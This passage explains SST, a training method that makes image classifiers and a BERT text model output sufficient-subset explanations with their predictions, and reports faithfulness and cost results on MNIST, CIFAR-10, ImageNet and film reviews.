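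An explanation that is faithful under one kind of replacement may not be faithful under another. When Bassan, Eliav and Gur blackened everything outside the MNIST explanations from attack training, only 12% of the predictions stayed the same. Training with a black baseline raised this to 97%, but the explanations grew to 24% of the image and accuracy fell by 1.26 points. On CIFAR-10, they also trained with replacements drawn at random from the full range of pixel values. Those explanations covered half of the image, but only 16% passed the corresponding test.

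SST also works for text. On film reviews, a version of the language model BERT selected 29% of the words or word pieces on average. Replacing the rest with a mask token left 98% of predictions unchanged, and accuracy fell by 0.89 points.

Most of the computation in SST happens during training. Attack training took about 80 hours on ImageNet, compared with 21 for ordinary training, and about six times as long as ordinary training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Explaining an image then takes a fraction of a millisecond, because the trained network produces the explanation together with the prediction. On a network small enough to verify, a single verifier call could test the selected set.
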